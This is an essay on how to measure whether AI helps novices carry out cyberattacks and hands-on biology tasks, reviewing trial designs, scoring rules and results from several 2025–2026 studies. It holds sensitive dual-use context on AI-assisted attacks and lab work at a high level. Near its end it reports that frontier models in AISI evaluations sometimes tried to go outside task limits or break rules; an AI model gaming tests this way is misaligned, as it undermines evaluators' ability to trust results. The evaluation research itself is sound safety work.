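Aguirre and colleagues ran their randomised cyber trial for the UK's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Half could use AI models from 2025 as chat assistants, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude. The other half had no AI.

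Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, which covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. There were three attack chains, each a series of questions that led to a complete attack on a practice system.

At every skill level, most differences in completion were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

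A trial of this size cannot precisely measure a gain of 18 points. In an invented example, 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it. The difference is 17.5 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37. Showing that novices gained more than technical participants is even harder, because it requires comparing two uncertain differences. Kelly and colleagues estimate that such a comparison needs about four times the sample needed for a main effect. Aguirre and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as limited, though they note that other studies have also found that AI narrows skill gaps.

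This problem is much worse in smaller trials, since each participant contributes only a yes or a no. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory pilot with five people in each group and pass-or-fail results. Even if four of the five people with AI passed and only one of the five without it did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

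AI helped novices in the RAND trial most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than simply making them better at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes something similar in a case study of a novice starting capture-the-flag tasks with an agent framework. The agent lowered the initial barrier by providing an overview, structure and guidance. The study had no random assignment, so it supports the idea but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

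When AI helps people with an early stage of a task, the benefit can be hard to detect in the completion rate. Suppose AI raises the share of people who pass the first stage from 40% to 80% and has no effect after that. If a quarter of those who pass the first stage go on to finish, completion rises from 10% to 20%. A trial with 157 participants could easily miss that 10-point gain. In practice, the gain would probably be even smaller, because people who needed AI to pass the first stage are likely to find the later stages harder than those who would have passed without it.

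The models' safeguards also held participants back. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five of the whole AI group, had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what people could do with products that sometimes refuse to help. That is the relevant measure of the risk from those products, but it probably understates what the same models could have done without safeguards.

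### Why finishers' speed can mislead

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also has a more basic problem that a larger trial would not fix.

Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable but not the finishers, because AI can change who finishes. Imagine 100 people in each group, with an eight-hour limit and the same mix of abilities:

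| | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people who would finish either way | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 20 people who would finish only with AI | Not finished | 7 hours |
| 60 people who would never finish | Not finished | Not finished |
| Average among finishers | 3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average for everyone, with non-finishers counted as 8 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.6 hours |

AI helps 40 of the 100 people here and slows nobody down. But the average time among finishers rises with AI, because the finishers now include slower people who would otherwise have failed. The bias can also go the other way. If AI gave the second group the answer in an hour and did nothing for the first, the average among finishers would fall from three hours to two, even though nobody who could already do the task got faster.

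Nobody can tell from the published ratios which of these happened in the RAND trial, so the novices' figure of 2.2 may be too high or too low as an estimate of how much AI speeds up a given person. For a fairer comparison that includes everyone, researchers can count non-finishers at the time limit, as in the last row of the table, or plot the share of each whole group that has finished by each hour. *Project Fetch* has a related weakness, since the organisers compared speeds only on tasks that both teams completed.

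### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of the RAND challenges in which Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour. Together, the challenges cost less than $20. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful knowledge of computer security, and the people supervising the agent had little to do beyond getting it past processes that had stopped responding.

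Chat assistants in the first trial mostly helped novices get started, whereas the agent completed the attacks. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that users with no cyber expertise could now solve all of these challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. That seems likely for these particular challenges.

Still, this is an inference, because the researchers did not randomly assign any novices to use the agent. People who run such tests know that the task can be solved, and they can recognise when a program has hung. A novice might wait an hour in front of a frozen screen, or believe the agent if it reports that the attack is impossible. Some people would not get as far as the first prompt. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing the software may still daunt non-technical users, though chatbots can help with that too.

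Some evidence suggests that the user's expertise still affects results on harder problems. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the most common strategy among players of all kinds was to hand the whole challenge to the agent. On the harder challenges, people with little expertise pursued approaches that failed, while people who knew both security and AI scored higher because they could give the agent knowledge it lacked. An agent may therefore succeed more often when a researcher directs it than when a novice does.

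The targets in the retest were also passive. They had weaknesses to find, but nobody was watching them, whereas a real organisation may have staff who notice an intruder and shut them out. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and completion would be harder to standardise because the difficulty would depend on the defenders' skill.

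### Floors and ceilings

Almost everyone failed the harder chains in the first RAND trial. Because of this floor effect, the difference between the groups was bound to be close to zero, even if people with AI understood the systems better and got nearer to the flag. The 2025 laboratory trial, which also found no substantial rise in novices' completion of complex procedures, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

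The retest suggests that a new trial with agents could have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Suppose everyone with an agent finishes. Completion in that group is then 100%, and the uplift in percentage points is 100 minus the control group's completion rate. In other words, it equals the share of the control group that fails. Here is how that would look for one agent and three tasks, again with invented numbers:

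| Task | Completion without AI | Completion with an agent | Uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 100% | 20 points | 1.25 |
| Moderate | 30% | 100% | 70 points | 3.3 |
| Hard | 2% | 100% | 98 points | 50 |

The agent does equally well on all three tasks, so the differences in uplift come entirely from how hard the tasks are for people without AI. Researchers would correctly report a modest effect if they chose the easy task and an enormous one if they chose the hard task. Replacing the agent with a much better one would not change any of these figures.

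The RAND challenges would produce the same pattern. If novices with agents completed all of them, the uplift on the more difficult chains would be close to 100 points, because almost nobody completed those without AI. The uplift would be lower on the easiest chain, to the extent that people in the control group could finish it without AI. The chat assistants of 2025 showed almost no uplift on the difficult chains, so those chains would go from the smallest effect to the largest even though the tasks had not changed.

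Researchers can avoid a ceiling by making the task harder or by tightening the rules. AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are so high that AISI cannot calculate its measure, the length of task a model can complete reliably. The cap keeps different models comparable, though AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. In a novice trial, a tight cap would also restore differences between participants, but the completion rate would no longer measure what a person with a normal budget could achieve.

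A single project can have both problems. In the robot experiment, every group succeeded on the four shared tasks, but Claude alone was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude. Every group failed the final task, fetching the ball without human control, though Ilie and colleagues mention that a researcher with more robotics experience managed it. If the only outcome had been whether the robot fetched the ball on its own, the team without AI, the team with Claude and Claude alone would all have scored zero, and the results would not have shown a very large improvement made in less than a year.

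Anthropic chose the robot task partly because it was hard enough to fill a day but easy enough for the teams to make the progress needed to show uplift. Any trial needs a task of suitable difficulty, but the size of the uplift then depends partly on the difficulty chosen.

### The closest trial of people directing agents

No published randomised trial appears to have compared task completion between true novices with agents and similar people without AI. The closest is probably *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned computer science students to one of two AI tools and gave them 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One tool was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that could not see the code and offered only general help with syntax, in snippets of five lines or fewer. Both ran on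 GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026 standards.

An AI grader scored each page against 15 rules that the students could not see, such as whether the page was centred. The score was the share of rules that the page met, so partly finished pages also earned credit. A page that met all 15 would count as finished. The grader agreed almost perfectly with a human on a sample of 20 pages.

Students with the agent worked faster and scored higher than those with the chatbot. Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on a test of web programming beforehand also built better pages. That background made no detectable difference among students with the agent, because nearly all of them scored highly. This ceiling effect, observed in real participants, supports RAND's expectation that agents can bring less skilled people up to the level of more skilled ones, at least on a well-defined task.

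The students had an average of more than five years of coding experience, so they were not novices in the usual sense. Even the weakest could probably read an error message better than most people. The comparison group also had some AI help, so the trial cannot show how much an agent adds for someone who would otherwise have none. Balepur and colleagues recruited 59 students and excluded five who failed attention checks, leaving 54 in the analysis. Some of those checks came after the main task, so the tool students used could have affected how attentive they were. With only five exclusions, this is unlikely to explain the main result.

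About 79% of the students' prompts to the agent simply copied requirements from the task description. This is a problem for measuring completion, because to score it fairly, researchers have to define the end state precisely and tell participants what it is. A participant can then paste that definition into the prompt and let the agent do the rest. A person with a harmful aim has no such list and would have to work out what a finished job looks like. Trials with very clear instructions may therefore overstate what novices could do with agents on their own.

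After the main task, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their pages with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent had lost most of their advantage. They started with better code but understood it less well, and answered far fewer questions about it correctly. A high completion rate with an agent therefore measures the person and the agent together, and it can fall quickly when the agent is gone. This may matter little for misuse, since an attacker would normally keep the agent, but it would matter if the developer cut off the attacker's account halfway through.

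## Partial credit for stages reached

Researchers can give participants credit for an unfinished task by dividing it into stages, deciding what shows that someone has passed each one, and scoring how far each participant gets.

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven AI models as agents, without novices, on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. None of the models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, completed the attack, so counting only completions would have shown no progress in eighteen months. But with the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest.

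### From checkpoints to a score

A checkpoint works best if it describes a state of the work, such as a page that loads, rather than an action, such as typing a particular command, because people and agents can reach the same state in different ways. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also recommends results that depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion. An instrument reading is better than a note that the yield looked high.

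Suppose a trial asks novices to build the tennis club's booking site. The researchers set six checkpoints, ask a professional how long each stage would take, and give each stage points according to how many people failed it in a pilot. One participant gets the site online and storing bookings, but she never makes members log in, and she runs out of time on payments. (All the numbers are invented.)

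| Checkpoint | Expert time | Difficulty points | Did she pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server is running | 5 minutes | 1 | Yes |
| The page loads on the server | 5 minutes | 1 | Yes |
| The page loads on someone else's phone | 10 minutes | 1 | Yes |
| Members have to log in | 40 minutes | 3 | No |
| A booking is still there the next morning | 60 minutes | 2 | Yes |
| Members can pay for a court | 120 minutes | 4 | No |

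Her score depends on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end completion | Not finished | 0 |
| Simple count | 4 of 6 checkpoints | 67% |
| Furthest checkpoint passed | Fifth of 6 | 83% |
| Last checkpoint before the first failure | Third of 6 | 50% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 5 of 12 points | 42% |
| Weighted by expert time | 80 of 240 minutes | 33% |

The simple count is the easiest to explain, but it gives the same credit for starting a server as for taking payments. The furthest checkpoint ignores the missing login, which would be reasonable only if storing bookings required a login. This kind of dependence is common in laboratory work, where each stage uses the product of the last, but much less common in software. Stopping at the first failure has the opposite fault of giving her no credit for storing bookings. The two weighted scores are low because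 she did the quick, easy parts and left most of the work undone.

The choice of scoring rule matters more when AI helps with some stages more than others. A chat assistant that mostly helps people get started, as in RAND's cyber trial, will look more useful on a simple count of stages than on a score weighted by expert time.

### A model that uses only the order

All these percentages treat progress as a measurable amount. An ordinal model requires only that the stages have an order. For each stage, it compares the odds of getting at least that far with AI and without it. The most common version, the proportional-odds model, assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every stage and estimates that ratio from all participants' results.

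Here is an invented task with three stages for which the assumption holds exactly:

| How far people got | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 or further | 75% | 90% | 3 |
| Stage 2 or further | 25% | 50% | 3 |
| Stage 3 (finished) | 10% | 25% | 3 |

A completion measure would use only the bottom row, while the ordinal model uses all three, so it can usually detect an effect of this kind with fewer participants. The ordinal model also doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a stage is worth.

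The drawback is that a single odds ratio may not describe any stage well. In the earlier example, where AI helped only with the first stage, the share of people who passed that stage rose from 40% to 80%, an odds ratio of 6, while completion rose from 10% to 20%, an odds ratio of 2.25. A pooled estimate between these would understate the effect on the first stage and overstate the effect on completion, which is probably what a safety team cares about most. Researchers can check for this by estimating the ratio separately for each stage, but in a small trial those estimates will be very imprecise.

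### What happens after a failure

In a sequential design, each stage starts from whatever the participant produced in the one before, and a participant who fails a stage can't continue. This resembles real life, where an attacker isn't given a working replacement for a failed step, but the trial may produce no data on the later stages.

AISI ran into this problem with a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed to complete the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. This did not necessarily mean that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same simulation in three of ten attempts.

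A segmented design lets participants continue after failing a stage. The researchers prepare a correct intermediate state for each stage, and a participant who can't produce it starts the next stage from the prepared one. For example, a novice who never got the server running would receive a working server and move on to bookings.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for this design in hands-on trials. The design isolates the part of the procedure where people fail, which helps explain how AI makes a difference. It also lets everyone attempt every stage, even when the whole task is very hard. The paper calls for a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, which in a sequential design would leave almost no control participants in the later stages.

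The main drawback of segmentation is that passing separate stages is not the same as completing the task. If 60% of novices pass each of five segments, the share who pass all five could be anything from zero to 60%, depending on whether the same people keep passing. If each segment starts from perfect materials, even someone who passes all five has not shown that they could do the task without those materials, because a sloppy result in one stage can ruin the next. The prepared materials may also reveal what the earlier stage was supposed to produce.

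A compromise is to supply the prepared state only to participants who fail a stage. Those who finish without it have completed the whole task, so the trial can still measure a completion rate. But results from the later stages become harder to interpret, because a participant who failed may start from better materials than one who barely passed. An agent that starts halfway through also has no record of how the system was set up, so it will spend some of its time finding out.

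### The Los Alamos pilot

The researchers who argued for segmentation had run a small sequential trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which they published in December 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a routine procedure that took about three days. Five, chosen at random, had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a chat assistant, and the other five had only the internet.

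Each day was a stage that participants had to pass before starting the next. Anyone who failed could make a second attempt.

| Result | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt: passed day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First attempt: passed day 2, of those who reached it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| First attempt: passed day 3, of those who reached it | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
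| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's text gives inconsistent second-attempt figures for the internet group. It reports one additional success, which would bring the total from one to two, but then gives the total as three. The paper's record of each participant resolves the discrepancy by showing that two people in that group finished on their second attempt.

On the first attempt, participants with AI passed an average of 2.2 days out of three, and those without it passed 1.2. The completion rate was 60% with AI and 20% without. With five people in each group, chance would produce a completion gap at least that large about half the time, so the result is consistent with a large effect or no effect. The paper acknowledges this and describes the pilot as a test of whether such trials are feasible.

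After the second attempt, the gap in completion between the groups had narrowed to one person, but by then participants had received help from experts. An expert stepped in when someone was stuck, for example by helping to word another prompt, but did not spell out the next step. Participants who could go no further also got brief guidance before trying again. The second-attempt totals therefore measure what novices can do with the internet or AI plus occasional expert help. A lone attacker might not have that help, and it may have benefited the internet group more, since more of its members had failed. The record has no day 1 result for two of the internet group's second attempts, apparently because those two people resumed at day 2. Everyone else who tried again started from the beginning.

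Another weakness is that a checkpoint score would have given full marks to two people, one in each group, who passed all three days but had no detectable protein at the end (last row of the table). The daily checks relied mainly on whether bacteria had grown overnight, which showed that the work was on track but not that it had produced any protein.

The stages were also very unequal, with eight of the nine failures across the two attempts coming on day 2. A pass or fail for the day does not explain why, so the paper calls for future trials to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage as well. A table of passes and failures would also miss two problems with the AI models' help. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but participants then complained that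 its long answers slowed them down.

### Comparing only the people who got that far

On day 3 of the first attempt, all the remaining participants passed, but only four of the original ten were left, one without AI and three with it. All four had already got through the day that stopped most of the others, so their results don't establish that AI made no difference on day 3.

Comparing pass rates among only the participants who reached a later stage has the same problem as comparing finishers' speeds, because AI may have affected who got there. This can make a helpful AI look harmful.

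In a hypothetical trial, each group has 100 people, 40 strong and 60 weak. Without AI, all the strong participants pass stage 1 and none of the weak ones do. With AI, 40 of the weak ones pass too. AI also helps the strong ones a little with stage 2.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong participants who reached stage 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Weak participants who reached stage 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Strong participants who passed stage 2 | 30 | 32 |
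| Weak participants who passed stage 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Pass rate among people who reached stage 2 | 75% | 55% |
| Pass rate among all 100 | 30% | 44% |

AI helped both kinds of participant, but the pass rate among people who reached stage 2 fell by 20 points because the additional people it helped reach that stage were less likely to pass.

As with participants who quit, the remedy is to divide by everyone who started in the group. The Los Alamos first-attempt results for day 2 and day 3 then both become one of five without AI and three of five with it. These comparisons are fair, but the day 3 figure now measures progress through the task up to that point, not the difficulty of day 3. To learn whether AI helps with day 3 itself, researchers need everyone to attempt it, which is the strongest statistical reason for segmentation.

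### How much each stage should count

A simple count also assigns weights. Each stage counts equally, so a part of the task counts for more when the researchers divide it into more stages. Splitting the server stage into "rent a server" and "log in to it" would double its influence on the score without changing anything that participants do.

Early stages can dominate the score for this reason, especially if the AI is an agent. On the tennis site, an agent could probably pass the first three checkpoints within minutes of a one-sentence prompt. Suppose every novice with an agent then gets stuck on the login, while every novice without one fails to start the server. Neither group would have produced a site the club could use, but the simple count would show an uplift of 50 percentage points. Weighting by expert time would reduce the uplift to 8 points (20 minutes out of 240).

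Weights can be based on how much time and money each stage would take someone without AI. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did this for 13 high-impact past cyberattacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate how many days of work and how much money a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The experts gave ranges, saw another expert's reasoning or comments, and could then revise their estimates.

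The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total cost. The average shares were far from equal:

| Phase of the attack | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (carrying out the aim) | 18% |
| Exploitation | 10% |
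| Delivery | 8% |
| Command and control | 6% |
| Installation | 3% |

With equal weights, each phase would count for about 14%. A participant who completed only reconnaissance and weaponisation would score 29% with equal weights and 55% with these weights.

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to find out which phases evaluators and defenders should concentrate on, so scoring participants with their figures would be a new use and calls for caution. One unusual attack raised the average for actions on objectives from 11% to nearly 18%, which suggests that the weights depend a good deal on which attacks are sampled. The estimates are also for professionals. A stage that takes an expert ten minutes may stop a novice altogether, as the server did in the tennis example, so expert time is only a rough guide to difficulty for novices.

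The stages that cost people the most may not be the hardest for an AI. Rodriguez and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 50 practice challenges. It succeeded at 30% of the work on developing malicious software but only 6% of the work on exploiting vulnerabilities. The test's skill groups match the cost survey's phases only loosely, but if malware development belongs mostly to weaponisation, the model did better on a phase that costs human attackers more than three times as much as exploitation.

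A more basic limitation of weights is that they are added together, whereas the stages of an attack depend on one another. In a segmented trial, someone could pass every phase except installation and score 97%, but in a real attack, failing at installation might have stopped everything after it, despite its small weight. A table of results for each stage is therefore more useful than a weighted total alone, though researchers can add the total for readers who want one number.

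### Average steps and full completions

The two kinds of result can differ widely, as they do on AISI's simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. The network has no active defenders, and the agent starts with access to it. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), added results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

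| Agent | Average steps reached (of 32) | Attempts that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

By average steps, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 are almost level. By completions, one had never finished and the other had, which might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a model can carry out an attack alone. (With ten attempts each, the difference between zero and one could easily be luck.)

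The averages also don't show how the attempts were distributed. If three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two steps more than the average for Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three completed attempts, so the typical attempt did not get six steps further. For Kimi K3, the nine unfinished attempts averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than the average for Opus 4.6.

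CAISI's other test in the same assessment, which scores models on how many milestones they reach in 41 software-security tasks, shows a similar pattern. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the top milestone on any task, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. A reader who saw only the 32% might assume the model had succeeded at about a third of the tasks.

The steps on the company network also differ in length. In the study of seven models, the best single attempt reached 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that an expert would need roughly 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, which puts the attempt at 43% by time. The later steps evidently take much longer. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to about 20 hours. If the estimate for the first 22 steps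 stayed at 6 hours, the same attempt would now score 30% by time.

The place where an agent stops is also hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly less compute than any other model tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. A test that ended at step 7 would have ranked it first. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A segmented test could help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only lost track of its plan might pass step 12 if it started there.

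### Routes that skip the checkpoints

Researchers who use a fixed list of checkpoints assume they know how participants will complete the task, and that assumption is less safe when participants use agents. A novice might ask for a booking site, and the agent might set up an account with a commercial booking service instead of building anything. Members could log in, book a court and pay, and the page would load on anyone's phone. But she would have no server of her own, so she would miss the first two checkpoints and score 67% on a simple count, the same as the participant with no login and no payments.

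Agents have found their own routes on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network whose designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On such a network, a list of expected steps could give a low score to a successful attack.

Once a participant passes a later checkpoint, researchers can give credit for earlier ones, but only if the later one requires them. Otherwise the first tennis participant would get credit for a login that does not exist. The trial therefore needs a map of which stages depend on which, and the map must allow for more than one route. A participant who completes the task should get full marks, whatever stages the agent skipped.

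Not every shortcut deserves credit, however. A real club could use a ready-made booking service, but if an agent gets through only because of a flaw in the test, the participant has made no progress that would carry over to the real task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to go outside the task's limits or break its explicit rules.

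## One laboratory trial scored several ways

In summer 2025, the American nonprofit Active Site ran a laboratory trial to find out whether chat assistants help novices do hands-on biology. The trial is useful for comparing outcome measures because its organisers applied several of them to the same people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI completed the main set of tasks no more often than people without it, but that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps recorded along the way.

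### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The AI group could use any chat assistant from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before random assignment. Firewalls blocked the internet group's access to AI tools, but four of its members later admitted to using AI at least once. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

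There were five tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- micropipetting, or handling very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring the amount of a genetic molecule

The core sequence consisted of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they could not start virus production until they had succeeded at keeping cells alive.

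The trial measured success with laboratory tests of what participants produced, rather than by judging how convincing their plans sounded. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Each participant had a secret code for submitting samples and a nickname for everything else. Two couriers who knew which group each participant was in collected the samples and shuffled them together before testing.

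Even the strictest measure in this trial was easier than the real task. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. They also gave participants ready-made DNA, so those who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production. "Completing the core sequence" therefore meant passing three separate tasks, without having to use the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could have run a whole project alone.

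### The main result

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that anyone who failed any of them would fail to construct a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is so wide that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

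These figures count all 153 people in their assigned groups, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the risk ratio was almost the same, at 0.80.

### Why there were so few completions

Before the trial, the organisers had to guess how many people would succeed so they could work out how many participants they needed. Their guesses were badly wrong for two of the three core tasks.

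| Success rate | Assumed without AI | Observed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If the assumptions had been right, about 14 people without AI and 31 with it would have completed the core sequence, and a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers also expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the reverse happened.

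With so few completions, the trial could detect only very large effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial of that size would be hard to arrange, since the actual one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR.

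Outside experts were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the primary outcome that 77 people made before they knew the results. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median forecast of completion | Internet only | With AI |
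|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine how the tasks look to a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so their median is not very precise. But a trial team that relied on specialists alone to set task difficulty could easily get a floor effect like this one.

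### Standards that changed during the trial

Hong and colleagues registered their plan before participants started, but they amended several standards later.

| Task | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Added an easier standard that let people move on to other tasks | Day 2 |
| Molecular cloning | Cut the amount of DNA required for the milestone to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample |
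| Virus production | Cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth | After the trial ended, before the researchers learned who was in which group |

The change to the virus production target matters most because it affected the primary outcome. The organisers had given participants too little DNA to make the original target realistic, so they reset it to match what their own staff could achieve. They did not yet know which results came from the AI group, so they could not have chosen a target to favour either side. The new target could still have changed the estimated uplift by chance. With four completions in one group and five in the other, reclassifying one or two people would have been enough.

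They also changed the statistical test, because the one they had registered is unreliable with so few successes. They chose the replacement before they knew which participants were in which group.

### Single tasks and milestones

The plan listed success at each of the four main tasks as a secondary outcome. It also set a milestone for each task, a lower standard that showed substantial progress.

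| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Success, internet only | Success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

In micropipetting, the warm-up task, 81.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 77.6% of the group without AI. The AI group therefore had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences, or of the differences in milestones, was statistically significant.

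Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, with a risk ratio of 1.25 and a p-value of 0.059. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have roughly doubled the p-value. Among regular attenders, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, with a p-value of 0.025. Excluding the other participants makes this comparison less reliable, although the two groups lost almost the same number of people. It was also one of several comparisons that were not corrected for multiple testing.

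The evidence supports a speed benefit in cell culture, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). For people who never succeeded, the average counts their time up to a fixed cutoff. Hong and colleagues had planned this analysis but classed it as exploratory, and they found no clear difference in speed on the other main tasks.

The virus-production row contains an oddity. Ten people with AI reached the milestone, but 14 succeeded at the task, so at least four succeeded without ever passing the milestone. The milestone measured how well an intermediate stage had worked, while success depended on how much virus came out at the end. Someone could do poorly on the first measurement and still produce enough virus, especially after the organisers had lowered the final threshold. A reader who saw only the milestones would conclude that AI had made no difference to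 virus production, although success was about one and a half times as common with AI. (That difference could also be chance, as it comes from 14 people and nine.)

### Analyses added after the trial

Because the planned comparisons had so little statistical power, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one model. The model accounts for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. It also moves the estimate for each task part of the way towards the average, assuming that AI affects similar tasks in broadly similar ways. Data from tasks with many successes can then improve the estimates for tasks with few.

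| Estimate | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, counted directly (planned) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from the model (added later) | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the model (added later) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Under the model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task is about 86%. Hong and colleagues also conclude that the data probably rule out an average effect greater than 2.6-fold.

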